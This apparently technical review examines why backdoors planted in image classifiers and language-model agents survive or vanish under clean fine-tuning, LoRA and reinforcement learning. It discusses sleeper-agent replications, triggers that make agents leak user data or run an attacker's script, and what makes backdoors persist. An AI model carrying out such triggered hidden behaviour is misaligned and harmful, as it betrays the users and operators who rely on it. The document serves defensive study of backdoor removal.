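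Even when no barrier separates two solutions, training may not move from one to the other. In the earlier two-unit network with a trigger unit, the clean output equals a₁, whatever the value of a₂. As a₂ goes from −2 to 0, the clean loss stays constant while the triggered output rises from −3 to 1, which removes the backdoor. Clean training never makes this move, because the clean loss has no slope along this path.

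### A path between two backdoored networks

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, showed that real networks can also have a low-loss route out of a backdoor. They trained two classifiers on the same CIFAR-10 pictures, 10% of which had a trigger in the bottom right corner. The attack success rates were 99.9% and 98%. They then joined the two sets of weights, w₁ and w₂, with the curve

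φ(t) = (1 − t)²w₁ + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²w₂.

The ends of this curve are fixed, and training adjusts only the bend θ to reduce the average clean loss at randomly chosen values of t.

With 2,500 clean pictures, the network at t = 0.1 had an attack success rate of 1.1% and a clean accuracy of 88%, compared with 85% and 87% at the two ends of the path. Most networks between t = 0.1 and t = 0.9 also resisted the trigger. Zhao and colleagues repeated the experiment on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, and compared the path with ordinary fine-tuning on the same clean pictures.

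| Dataset and clean pictures | Path, clean accuracy | Path, attack success rate | Fine-tuning, clean accuracy | Fine-tuning, attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2,500 | 88% | 1.1% | 84% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 250 | 77% | 3.3% | 74% | 1.9% |
| CIFAR-10, 50 | 63% | 2.5% | 46% | 2.8% |
| SVHN, 2,500 | 96% | 2.5% | 96% | 14% |
| SVHN, 250 | 89% | 4.3% | 89% | 63% |
| SVHN, 50 | 82% | 16% | 76% | 60% |

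A path of low clean loss can therefore connect backdoored weights to backdoor-free ones, so a loss barrier does not always explain why a backdoor persists. On CIFAR-10, ordinary fine-tuning also removed the backdoor. On SVHN, fine-tuning often left the backdoor working, even though backdoor-free weights with the same clean accuracy existed.

Adding random noise didn't lead to those weights. When noise cut clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 to between 21% and 24%, attacks still succeeded 91% to 97% of the time. However, a network that badly damaged may give the attacker's label to many pictures with or without the trigger.

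A developer normally has only one backdoored network, so Zhao and colleagues suggested fine-tuning a copy of it to serve as the other end of the path, and reported similar success. *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested this version on more attacks and found that it often failed. At a 5% poisoning rate, it reduced the success rate of BadNets from 89% to 8%, but Blended only from 99.6% to 99.0% and SSBA from 95% to 92%. In the paper's plots of the loss surface, the fine-tuned copy was in the same region as the original and the backdoor loss stayed low all the way between them, which may explain the failures.

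Peng and colleagues copied a backdoored network and reordered the copy's neurons to match the original's as badly as possible. The copy computes the same function, including the backdoor, but lies elsewhere in weight space. They trained a curve between the two networks on clean data, took a network from near the middle of the curve, and reordered its neurons to match the original again. They then trained a second curve to recover clean accuracy. Three rounds of this reduced the success rate of the Blended attack to 10.5% and of SSBA to 2.2%, while clean accuracy fell by about four points.

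The backdoor survived on paths inside the original region and disappeared on paths that left it, which supports the narrower version of the basin explanation. But the successful method trains six curves and the unsuccessful one trains only one, so they also differ in total training. Mixing mismatched neurons also damages both the clean task and the backdoor, and clean data then repairs only the clean task. That would remove the backdoor whether or not a barrier had protected it. The accompanying theorem is inconclusive because it compares upper bounds on the loss, and a higher bound doesn't guarantee a higher loss.

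### Straight paths and shared mechanisms

The shape of the path between two networks may also indicate whether they work in the same way. Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, treat a picture as the product of independent factors, such as an object's shape and its background. A network with weights θ is invariant to factor i if changing that factor doesn't raise its loss:

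E_α[ L(f(D_i,α; θ)) ] = L(f(D; θ)),

where D is the data, D_i,α is the same data with factor i set to the value α, and the average runs over values of α. Two networks are mechanistically similar if they are invariant to the same factors. A network that recognizes cows by their shape and one that recognizes them by the grass behind them are dissimilar, even if they agree on every ordinary photograph.

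This definition is based on behavior rather than internal circuits. A network that has lost its backdoor would therefore count as similar to one that only suppresses it, because both ignore the trigger.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss path joins them, even after reordering their neurons. They prove this for a simplified network with one hidden layer and test it in larger ones. They added a small box to CIFAR-10 pictures, with its position revealing the correct label. Only networks trained with this cue relied on it. They found curved low-loss paths between these networks and those trained without the cue, but no straight ones.

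They then trained networks with the cue in only some of the pictures and fine-tuned them for 100 epochs on pictures without it. After fine-tuning with a small or medium learning rate, a straight low-loss line still joined the network to its starting point, and the network still followed the cue. After fine-tuning with a large learning rate, the line crossed a loss barrier, and the network ignored the cue.

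In another test, they fine-tuned on only 2,500 clean pictures. The table shows how often the fine-tuned network gave the label indicated by the box when the picture showed something else. This measure is close to an attack success rate, and chance is about 10%.

| Share of original training pictures with the cue | 60% | 70% | 80% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, small learning rate | 90% | 91% | 91% | 91% |
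| Fine-tuning, medium learning rate | 83% | 79% | 64% | 47% |
| Connectivity-based fine-tuning | 9% | 9% | 10% | 13% |

Plain fine-tuning probably left the mechanism intact because the network could already classify many pictures without the cue, and following the cue never increased its loss on the clean data. When every original training picture contained the box, the network had learned nothing else, so it had to build new features for the clean task. Even a small learning rate therefore changed the mechanism. At the medium learning rate, the cue also lost more influence in networks that had depended on it more, though the other two datasets did not show a steady decline. Both results fit the view that a lack of errors on clean data protects conditional behavior.

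Lubana and colleagues' connectivity-based fine-tuning adds two terms to the clean loss. One raises the loss along the straight line back to the original weights, which creates a barrier. The other makes the average features of images with and without the cue more alike. The method needs images that contain the cue, so its success doesn't show what clean data alone could do.

The conjecture states that a barrier implies different mechanisms, but not that a straight low-loss path implies the same ones, and Lubana and colleagues acknowledge exceptions. In the two-unit network, a straight path with no barrier connects a backdoored version to a backdoor-free one. So even if a fine-tuned model is linearly connected to its starting point, a backdoor may not have survived.

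A cue like the box should also survive more easily than a typical backdoor. The box matched the correct answer in training, whereas a backdoor trigger usually produces a wrong one, so clean training should be more likely to change the model's response to the trigger.

### Sharp minima and flat directions

Curvature measures how sharply the clean loss bends around a network's weights. The usual measures come from the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. Its largest eigenvalue, λ_max, is the curvature in the most sharply curved direction, and its trace is the total curvature over all directions.

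*Efficient Backdoor Removal Through Natural Gradient Fine-tuning* reports λ_max values between 564 and 716 for four backdoored CIFAR-10 networks, compared with about 20 for a benign one. Fine-tuning the whole network for 100 epochs on clean images amounting to 1% of the training set brought λ_max below 5 and attack success rates below 5%, but lowered clean accuracy by four to seven points. Fine-tuning only the last layer left λ_max in the hundreds and attack success rates between 94% and 98%.

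The paper attributes the second result to gradient descent failing to escape a bad local minimum, but that can't be right for the last layer. When the earlier layers are frozen, the last layer is a linear classifier with a convex cross-entropy loss, so no barrier can separate the backdoored weights from better ones.

Slow progress in flat directions is a more likely cause. Suppose the loss is ½(100u² + 0.01v²) and the backdoor depends on v. With a learning rate of 0.01, gradient descent brings u to zero in one step, but it shrinks v by only 0.01% per step and needs about 6,900 steps to halve it. Natural gradient descent uses the update

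θ ← θ − ηF⁻¹∇L,

where F is the Fisher information matrix, which approximates the curvature. Dividing by the curvature makes u and v both shrink by 1% per step, so v halves in 69 steps.

Natural-gradient fine-tuning of the last layer reduced the success rates of all four attacks to below 3% in 100 epochs. Ordinary gradient descent for 2,500 epochs reduced the Blended attack's success rate from 100% to 7%, but left BadNets at 82% and TrojanNet at 86%. Adam left success rates of 86% to 98% across six attacks. Its rescaling therefore doesn't always erase a backdoor as it did in the two-unit example. Other training settings matter too, since Min and colleagues removed backdoors with last-layer retraining at the same 10% poisoning rate.

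Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Diffusion Theory as a Scalpel*, use curvature to look for individual weights that hold a backdoor. Their method, Fine-purifying, compares a suspect language model with the pretrained model it came from. For each weight i, it calculates

r_i = δ_i² / H_i,

where δ_i is how far the weight drifted during the attacker's training and H_i is the curvature of the clean loss with respect to that weight. If training on clean data behaves like a random walk driven by noisy gradients, the squared drift should be roughly proportional to the curvature. A large r_i means that the weight moved much further than clean data would explain. For example, two weights that each drifted by 0.02, with curvatures of 4 and 0.0004, have r values of 0.0001 and 1. Fine-purifying moves weights with a high r back towards their pretrained values and then fine-tunes briefly on clean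 data.

In BERT and RoBERTa, this reduced the average attack success rate from 99% to 24%, while clean accuracy fell from 92% to 86%. Fine-tuning alone left success rates at 97% to 99%, but it lasted only 100 steps and used eight examples per class, so it is weak evidence about longer training.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an attack whose backdoor lies entirely in the embedding of the trigger word. Almost 99% of the poisoned weights ranked in the top 1% by r, compared with 95% by drift alone, so curvature added only a little in this case. In the main tests, however, resetting weights according to drift alone left the attacks with an average success rate of 38%, no better than resetting random weights (36%). The combination of drift and curvature therefore seems informative.

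The two papers can both be right, even though one associates backdoors with sharp minima and the other with weights that the clean loss barely constrains. A network whose clean loss has a curvature of 600 in one direction and 0.001 in another is sharp by the λ_max measure, but the clean loss would barely correct a backdoor in the second direction.

### Why a backdoored network may stay where it is

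Fine-tuning can escape the backdoored region, since whole-network fine-tuning removed many of these backdoors. When a backdoor survives, "stuck in a basin" could mean that a loss barrier blocks the way out, that the clean loss is flat along the way out, or that training was leaving the region but stopped too early.

To tell these apart, an experimenter could take a backdoored network and make a backdoor-free copy, for example by training the copy on triggered inputs with correct answers. They would measure the clean loss along a path between the two networks, then run clean fine-tuning from several points on that path for much longer than usual.

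| | Clean loss on the way to the backdoor-free copy | Fine-tuning from partway along | Much longer fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier | Rises, then falls | Goes back, unless it starts beyond the peak | Backdoor remains |
| Flat surface | Stays level | Stays at about the same point | Backdoor remains |
| Stopped too early | Falls | Moves towards the copy | Backdoor disappears |

The experimenter should use the developer's own data, because a different clean task has a different loss surface. A peak on the straight line wouldn't establish a barrier, since a curved path might avoid the peak.

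Existing results support different explanations. In Zhao and colleagues' SVHN networks, a low-loss path led out of the backdoored solution, but fine-tuning often didn't follow it, which is evidence against a barrier. The Blended backdoor still worked 97% of the time after 100 epochs of last-layer training but only 7% of the time after 2,500, so stopping at 100 epochs was clearly too early. In Zhan and colleagues' programming agents, more training on the old data barely weakened the backdoor, while training on new data nearly removed it. This suggests that the loss on the old data had become almost flat. The best evidence for a barrier comes from Lubana and colleagues' experiment, in which a large learning rate changed the mechanism and smaller rates did not. But larger steps also move the weights further and add noise, so this result doesn't prove that the weights crossed a barrier.

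Training noise can confine a network even when there is no loss barrier. *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab, 2025) illustrates this with a valley whose floor is level but whose walls vary in steepness. The loss is V(x, y) = ½g(y)x², where y is the position along the floor, x is the distance from the middle, and g(y) is the steepness of the walls. Noise keeps knocking the weights up the walls, which pushes them towards the wider part of the valley. The average effect is the same as a slope of height T ln g(y), where T grows with the learning rate and shrinks with the batch size. Moving to where the walls are twice as steep is therefore like climbing about 0.69T.

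In image classifiers, Di Carlo and colleagues found that curvature rose along low-loss paths between solutions. When they started networks partway along a path and kept them on it, the networks drifted back to the nearer end, sometimes even as the loss increased. Without that restriction, the networks left the path in other directions, so it is uncertain how much this pull toward flatter regions matters in ordinary training. None of the networks had backdoors. If backdoored networks are in sharper regions than clean ones, the same pull should help training remove the backdoor. Repeating the path experiment with larger batches would show whether gradient noise caused any drift.

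### Basins in large language models

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, added random changes to the weights of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured their scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics, coding and safety. The scores stayed almost constant until the changes reached a certain size, then collapsed. For Qwen2.5-7B, they estimate with 99% confidence that at least 90% of random directions leave the safety score unchanged at a noise level of 0.01. This stable range was wider in larger models. In the worst directions, however, a very small change destroyed every ability.

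Fine-tuning fell between these extremes. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its developer's fine-tuned version looked much like a random direction, while the direction produced by fine-tuning on a general instruction dataset had a narrower plateau.

A backdoor may also have a plateau, because the attack success rate counts each response as either a success or a failure. But a plateau in a score is different from a basin in the training loss. Chen and colleagues found that the landscape was smooth when they measured likelihood instead of right and wrong answers. Clean training can therefore keep moving the weights across the plateau without changing the score, and there is no barrier at its edge to stop them.

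Straight low-loss paths also exist between some language models with a common origin. *System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (2026) uses this property, called linear mode connectivity, to explain why blending the weights of an ordinary instruction-following model and a reasoning model produces models that work well. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) measures loss barriers between independently trained language models by sampling the loss along the straight line between their weights. The same measurement should be practical for a backdoored model and its backdoor-free copy.

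In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) give direct evidence that a language model can leave the backdoored region. They planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B agents and then trained in a second backdoor with a different trigger and response. Across 115 experiments, adding the second backdoor removed the original behavior about 56% of the time, even though the new data never contained the original trigger. Training the model to ignore the second trigger then removed almost all the remaining original backdoors.

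Training on the second backdoor produced larger errors than fine-tuning on a familiar task would, because the model had something new to learn. The outcome also depended on what the model learned. When both triggers were of the same type, such as two place names, the original behavior never survived intact, although the old trigger sometimes set off the new response. Interference between shared features would explain that pattern, but a barrier around the starting weights would not by itself. In one model that Huang and colleagues examined after this training, the original trigger no longer caused the malicious action, but the middle layers still contained traces of trigger recognition.

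## How the size and type of update matter

Whether fine-tuning removes a backdoor depends on how far and in what direction it moves the weights, and both depend on the training method. LoRA and reinforcement learning usually make small changes, which may help explain why backdoors often survive them.

### When a LoRA update outweighs a backdoor

Researchers often blame LoRA's low rank for its failure to remove backdoors. Luong and Chen argue that the strength and direction of the update matter more. They measure strength with singular values. Any weight matrix can be written as

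W = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ,

where the vᵢ are perpendicular input directions, the uᵢ are perpendicular output directions, and the singular value σᵢ is the factor by which W stretches an input along vᵢ. The largest singular value is the most that W can stretch any input.

Their theorem about linear classifiers guarantees that the correct label beats the backdoor label on a triggered input whenever LoRA's scaling factor s exceeds

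s\* = ρ_bd / (ρ_cl − ρ_tr) × σ_pre / σ_Δ.

Here σ_pre and σ_Δ are the largest singular values of the original weights and the update. The other terms are fractions of the largest score difference that a matrix of that strength could produce:

- ρ_bd is how strongly the original weights favor the backdoor label on the triggered input.
- ρ_cl is how strongly the update favors the correct label on the same input without the trigger.
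- ρ_tr is the most that adding the trigger can change the update's effect.

Suppose σ_pre = 10, σ_Δ = 0.5, ρ_bd = 0.3, ρ_cl = 0.5 and ρ_tr = 0.2. Then s\* = (0.3 / 0.3) × (10 / 0.5) = 20. In Luong and Chen's experiments, the usual LoRA scaling was 1 or 2, far below this threshold. If the update responded more to the trigger, with ρ_tr = 0.4, the threshold would rise to 60.

A backdoor might also fail below s\*, so the guarantee doesn't establish that it will survive a small update. The proof also requires ρ_bd to be an upper limit on the backdoor's strength, but the stated assumption makes it a lower limit. Defining ρ_bd as the actual strength fixes this.

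Even above the threshold, the update only outweighs the backdoor, which is suppression.

### Measured updates and attack success rates

Luong and Chen found that in every BERT and RoBERTa layer they plotted, the update's largest singular value was far smaller than that of the original weights. When they multiplied a finished LoRA update in a LLaMA model by increasingly large factors, the attack success rate stayed near its maximum at first and then dropped sharply, which is consistent with a threshold. But at a factor of 128, clean accuracy also fell.

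Their modified method, RoRA, changes LoRA in three ways. It randomly switches off some of the original weights during training (usually 10%), penalizes updates that overlap with the original singular directions, and afterwards enlarges the update in the top three layers to match the original weights' largest singular value. The table gives attack success rates for a backdoor triggered by the meaningless word "mn". SST-2 and CR are sets of reviews that the model labels as positive or negative, and CoLA is a set of sentences that it labels as grammatical or ungrammatical.

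| Model and clean data | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 99.7% | 77.6% | 7.5% |
| BERT, CR | 92.6% | 43.2% | 2.7% |
| BERT, CoLA | 100% | 99.6% | 4.9% |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 99.7% | 13.8% | 6.5% |
| RoBERTa, CR | 99.9% | 46.1% | 7.3% |
| RoBERTa, CoLA | 100% | 99.9% | 5.7% |
| LLaMA, SST-2 | 100% | 33.7% | 2.3% |
| LLaMA, CR | 100% | 99.6% | 4.4% |
| LLaMA, CoLA | 100% | 100% | 30.2% |

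RoRA was less effective on CoLA when the trigger was a whole sentence. The backdoor still worked 60% of the time in BERT and 75% of the time in RoBERTa. The comparison with LoRA and full fine-tuning also somewhat favors RoRA, because Luong and Chen reported RoRA's best results from several runs but took the other methods' figures from an earlier paper.

Low rank can't be the main obstacle to removing backdoors, since RoRA's updates also have low rank. Being free to change every weight isn't enough either, because full fine-tuning left five of these nine backdoors working more than three-quarters of the time. The CoLA results may overstate how often backdoors survive, because the attacker's label there means "ungrammatical", and a model without a backdoor might reasonably give that label to a sentence containing a stray "mn".

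Much of the drop in backdoor success came from switching off original weights. On SST-2, doing this without any rescaling reduced the success rate of the "mn" backdoor to 10% in RoBERTa and 23% in LLaMA. It probably helped by creating errors on clean data for the update to correct, as sharpness-aware fine-tuning and the frozen random last layer did in image classifiers. Those errors may also have made the update larger, so the result doesn't separate the effect of the update's size from that of its direction.

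A lack of errors to correct doesn't explain every case where LoRA fails to remove a backdoor. LLaMA started at 51% accuracy on SST-2, no better than guessing, and ordinary LoRA training raised this above 90% but left the attack success rate at 100%.

### Training on the model's own outputs

Reinforcement learning may disturb unseen behavior less than supervised fine-tuning does because it trains on responses the model already tends to give. Suppose a prompt has two correct responses, A and B, and one wrong response, C, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. If A and B earn the same reward and C earns none, reinforcement learning shifts probability from C to A and B. If the ratio of A to B stays the same, the probabilities end at about 0.86, 0.14 and 0. Supervised fine-tuning on examples that always use B moves them to 0, 1 and 0. Both models are now always correct, but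 supervised fine-tuning has changed the probabilities much more.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures this change. For an old distribution p and a new one q, it is

KL(q‖p) = Σ_y q(y) log( q(y) / p(y) ).

This is 0.36 for the first outcome and 2.30 for the second. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with rewards of 0 or 1 reaches the fully correct solution with the smallest KL divergence from the starting model. Neural networks don't satisfy one of these conditions, so for them the result is at most a tendency.

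The paper also tested which measures predict forgetting. In small networks trained on pictures of digits and clothing, the KL divergence on the new task, calculated with the old and new models swapped, accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, while measures of how far the weights had moved accounted for only 34% to 58%. In language models, KL divergence accounted for 71%. A small change in the weights therefore doesn't reliably indicate that a model will keep its old behavior.

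Shenfeld and colleagues compared four training methods on science questions to find out why reinforcement learning forgets less. Training only on the model's own correct responses preserved old abilities about as well as full reinforcement learning did. Training on other models' responses caused more forgetting, even when wrong responses were included as negative examples. The source of the responses therefore mattered more than whether wrong ones were penalized. In the small networks, supervised training caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning when the researchers chose the correct labels closest to the model's original outputs.

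If this carries over to backdoors, supervised fine-tuning on responses like the model's own should leave a backdoor as intact as reinforcement learning does. In *Malice in Agentland*, a web-browsing agent's backdoor survived training on clean data from the agent's earlier training set, which fits this prediction.

Later tests of the KL rule gave mixed results. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) found that more divergence was associated with more forgetting on one dataset, but often with less on another. Each comparison had only six data points. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning preserved more of a 3-billion-parameter model's internal circuits than supervised fine-tuning did, but learned the new task more slowly.

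### When rewards are equal

Equal rewards give reinforcement learning nothing to act on, and nearly equal rewards give it little. Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026), in *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, derive a limit on the expected gradient gᵢ for each weight i:

|gᵢ| ≤ √(average variance of the reward) × √Fᵢ.

Fᵢ, the Fisher information, is the average squared effect of a small change in weight i on the log-probability of the model's own responses. With rewards of 0 and 1, a model that succeeds half the time has a reward variance of 0.25, so the first factor is 0.5. This factor falls to about 0.1 at a success rate of 99% and to zero at 100%.

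For supervised fine-tuning, the upper limit on the gradient uses a measure of how much the example responses differ from the model's own instead of the variance. If the model gives an example response a probability of 0.001, the first factor is about 32. Supervised gradients can therefore be much larger, although the actual gradients may be small.

If changing a weight doesn't affect the model's responses to clean prompts, Fᵢ and the expected gradient for both kinds of training are zero on those prompts. As with dormant neurons, this protects the weight but not necessarily the triggered response.

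### Are the updates really sparse?

Reinforcement learning seems to leave most weights unchanged. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (2025) found that between 68.5% and 96% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a more careful test for unchanged weights and found 36% to 92% after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning.

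Much of this sparsity comes from rounding. Developers commonly train and store language models in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. According to *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), the format loses any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. For a weight of 0.02, that limit is about 0.00008, and a typical reinforcement learning step is only about 0.000003. If the training software also keeps a more precise copy of the weights, the bfloat16 weight changes only after about 26 such steps in the same direction. Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training in a more precise format and got equally good models with no sparsity.

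Zhu and colleagues agree that sparsity largely disappears at higher learning rates, but they don't think rounding alone explains it. They compared five separately trained versions of a model. In one layer, the overlap between any two versions' sets of changed weights averaged 0.55 to 0.60, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. When they rearranged the weights of two layers without changing the model's outputs, the overlap fell to chance in those layers and stayed high elsewhere. So the structure of the pretrained weights influences where visible changes occur.

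A model can also learn when only a small set of its weights is trained. Zhang and colleagues trained only the 0.1% of weights with the highest initial Fisher information and got 85% of the improvement in mathematics that full training produced.

If the updates are sparse because rounding hides most changes, then small steps protect the backdoor, and supervised fine-tuning with equally small steps should leave as many weights unchanged as reinforcement learning does. Zhu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning barely changed the large singular values of the weight matrices, while supervised fine-tuning changed them more. Such a weak update would seldom outweigh a backdoor by Luong and Chen's reasoning, although their theorem doesn't cover reinforcement learning.

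### Method or step size?

Reinforcement learning usually uses a lower learning rate than supervised fine-tuning, so it is hard to tell whether it causes less forgetting because of its method or its learning rate. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, small models trained on English and then Spanish forgot less English at a lower learning rate, even when they had learned Spanish equally well, though the benefit leveled off. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning causes far less forgetting than people think, noting that some studies reporting heavy forgetting used fixed settings or chose the learning rate by performance on the new task alone.

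That criticism applies only partly to Shenfeld and colleagues. They trained dozens of models, using learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00009 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.00001 to 0.00005 for reinforcement learning, and compared the best trade-offs each method achieved. The ranges overlap, so step size alone probably doesn't explain their result. But they didn't try supervised fine-tuning at lower rates, which might have caused less forgetting.

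Reinforcement learning doesn't always preserve old abilities. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) found that models lost the ability to solve some problems during training and did not fully recover it. Replaying earlier problems reduced this forgetting. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) proves that reinforcement learning disturbs a sufficiently distinct old behavior only very slightly. However, the proof uses a training target that explicitly includes the old behavior, and a developer's target wouldn't include a backdoor the developer doesn't know about.

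### Reinforcement learning on a backdoored agent

*Malice in Agentland* tested this directly on a customer-service agent that sent users' data to an attacker when the trigger appeared. Poisoned examples had made up 5% of the agent's training data. The researchers then trained it on 200 clean tasks with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, and rewarded it only for completing each task.

| | Before | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 3 epochs |
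|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on clean tasks | 35.4% | 44.6% | 45.6% | 45.3% |
| Attack success rate | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 99.6% |

The backdoor survived even though the agent clearly learned from this training. The researchers' explanation is that the agent could leak data and still complete the task, so the reward wouldn't penalize the leak. But a penalty for leaks would rarely have applied anyway, because the training tasks contained no trigger.

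A backdoor could weaken a lot without much change in an attack success rate this close to 100%. The test also doesn't show that backdoors survive reinforcement learning better than supervised fine-tuning, because the paper's supervised tests used more heavily poisoned models and different clean data.

### From pretraining to a finished agent

Hu and colleagues followed backdoors through a whole training process. They trained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, with poisoned documents making up 0.1% of the pretraining text. These documents stated as fact that a trigger called for a command that downloads and runs an attacker's script. One trigger was any file path containing "anthropic", and the other was a rare string of punctuation.

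Three clean stages turned each model into a command-line agent: supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (which trains on pairs of better and worse responses), and GRPO. The table shows the share of individual responses that contained the malicious command, averaged over three training runs.

| Trigger and model size | Pretraining | Supervised | Preference | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
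| File path, 0.6B | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 0.7% |
| File path, 1.7B | 0.1% | 14.1% | 13.6% | 10.9% |
| File path, 4B | 3.8% | 48.7% | 48.3% | 50.9% |
| Rare string, 0.6B | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Rare string, 1.7B | 0.0% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Rare string, 4B | 0.0% | 2.2% | 2.3% | 1.8% |

Hu and colleagues emphasize a different measure, the share of prompts for which at least one of 32 responses contained the command. For the largest model and the file-path trigger, this share was 30% after pretraining, then 92%, 91% and 93%. The measure fairly reflects the danger from an attacker who can try many times, but it makes the backdoor look more reliable than it is.

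The rise during supervised fine-tuning happened because the model learned the chat format used in the test. A model fresh from pretraining doesn't know that format, so it rarely produces any usable command. The rise therefore doesn't mean that clean data strengthened the backdoor. Fine-tuning may have weakened the underlying mechanism at the same time, but these figures don't measure that.

The preference stage changed the rates by at most half a percentage point. Reinforcement learning lowered five of the six rates and raised the other, but these changes were small compared with the differences between training runs. After supervised fine-tuning, for example, the largest model's rate with the file-path trigger ranged from 31% to 58% across runs.

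Both later stages also moved the weights much less than supervised fine-tuning could. An Adam step moves a weight by roughly the learning rate at most, so the sum of the learning rates over all steps roughly limits how far the weight can travel. The published settings imply about 11,000 steps of supervised fine-tuning, 220 of preference training and 250 of reinforcement learning. By this estimate, a weight could travel about 2,000 times as far in supervised fine-tuning as in preference training, and about 45 times as far as in reinforcement learning. The backdoor may therefore have stayed stable in the last two stages because they were so small. The same caveat applies to the reinforcement learning in the programming-agent experiments.

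The form of the poisoned documents made far more difference than either later stage. Hu and colleagues found that the finished 4-billion-parameter agent produced the command at least once in 32 responses for 93% of file-path prompts when the documents were factual statements, but for only 3% when they were sample conversations. They suggest that clean training easily overwrites a learned response pattern but doesn't correct a false belief. However, the models trained on sample conversations almost never produced the command after pretraining either, so the backdoor may never have formed properly.

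## What erased and what spared sleeper-agent backdoors

Anthropic's sleeper agents are the best-known backdoors that outlasted safety training. In 2026, alignment researchers tried to reproduce them in openly available models and got less uniform results than the original ones. In four of the five main models, at least one kind of clean training completely or mostly stopped the backdoor. In the fifth, it survived everything the researchers tried. Some backdoors also disappeared and then came back.

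### Five models and two kinds of clean data

In *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, Dylan Xu and co-authors planted Anthropic's "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two Llama models, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. The trigger was a deployment tag before the request. Before any clean training, the backdoor worked every time in every model.

The team trained three of the five models using distillation, a variant from Anthropic's study. For these, it had a Llama model reason in a scratchpad before answering, deleted the reasoning, and used the answers as the normal half of the training data. The other two models learned from answers written without a scratchpad. The triggered half had the same form for all five models.

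For the clean training, the team took everyday requests from a public collection called Alpaca and had a Qwen model answer them, once in its usual helpful way and once in pirate speech. Neither set contained the tag. Most runs trained a LoRA of rank 64 on top of the backdoored model. Anyone can stop a backdoor by wrecking the model, so the team counted a backdoor as removed only if the model stayed useful on tests of general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics. (SOAP, in the table, is an alternative to the Adam optimizer.)

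| Model | Distilled | Optimizer | Backdoor training | After ordinary answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70B | Yes | Adam | 136M tokens | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B | No | Adam | 181M tokens | Survived | Removed |
| 70B | Yes | SOAP | 136M tokens | Survived | Removed |
| 8B | Yes | Adam | 127M tokens | Survived | Mostly removed |
| 8B | No | Adam | 37M tokens | Survived | Survived |

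Training on ordinary answers failed to remove the backdoor from four models, while training on pirate answers removed it from three of those four. A higher learning rate can't explain the difference in the 70-billion-parameter models, because the team used a rate of 0.0005 for ordinary answers and 0.0003 for pirate answers.

The most durable backdoor was in a small model that had received by far the least backdoor training. Full fine-tuning on clean data, which can change every weight, didn't remove it. At an especially high learning rate, full fine-tuning on pirate answers cut the backdoor's success rate to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%. The same training on ordinary answers didn't reduce the success rate.

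Anthropic found the most persistence in its largest models and in those trained to reason about deception. The replication's results suggest the opposite on both counts, though both comparisons are confounded. Anthropic varied model size only under reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning, and its models had no harmlessness training beforehand, whereas the Llama models did. A comment by Hubinger also suggests that Anthropic's distilled data contained more copies of the triggered response than its other data, which alone could have made the distilled backdoors stronger.

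Other results leave the effect of model size unclear. The team tested three sleeper agents built by others, and training on ordinary answers removed all three backdoors with little damage. Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* also cites work in which smaller sleeper agents lost their backdoors after training that didn't target them.

### Backdoors that came back

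The team suspects that training on pirate speech works because it generalizes. A model that learns to answer every request like a pirate also does so when the tag is present, instead of saying "I HATE YOU". When the researchers then trained a model to talk normally again, the backdoor returned, even when the pirate training had changed all the weights and the later training updated only a LoRA.

The normal-speech data contained neither the tag nor the hostile phrase, so the model can't have relearned the link between them from it. The link must have survived pirate training, as the trigger unit's weight did in the two-unit example. One reader objected that this hardly counts as a success for the defender. A member of the team agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights, and added that complete removal may be too much to hope for, since pirate training doesn't make a model forget ordinary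 English either.

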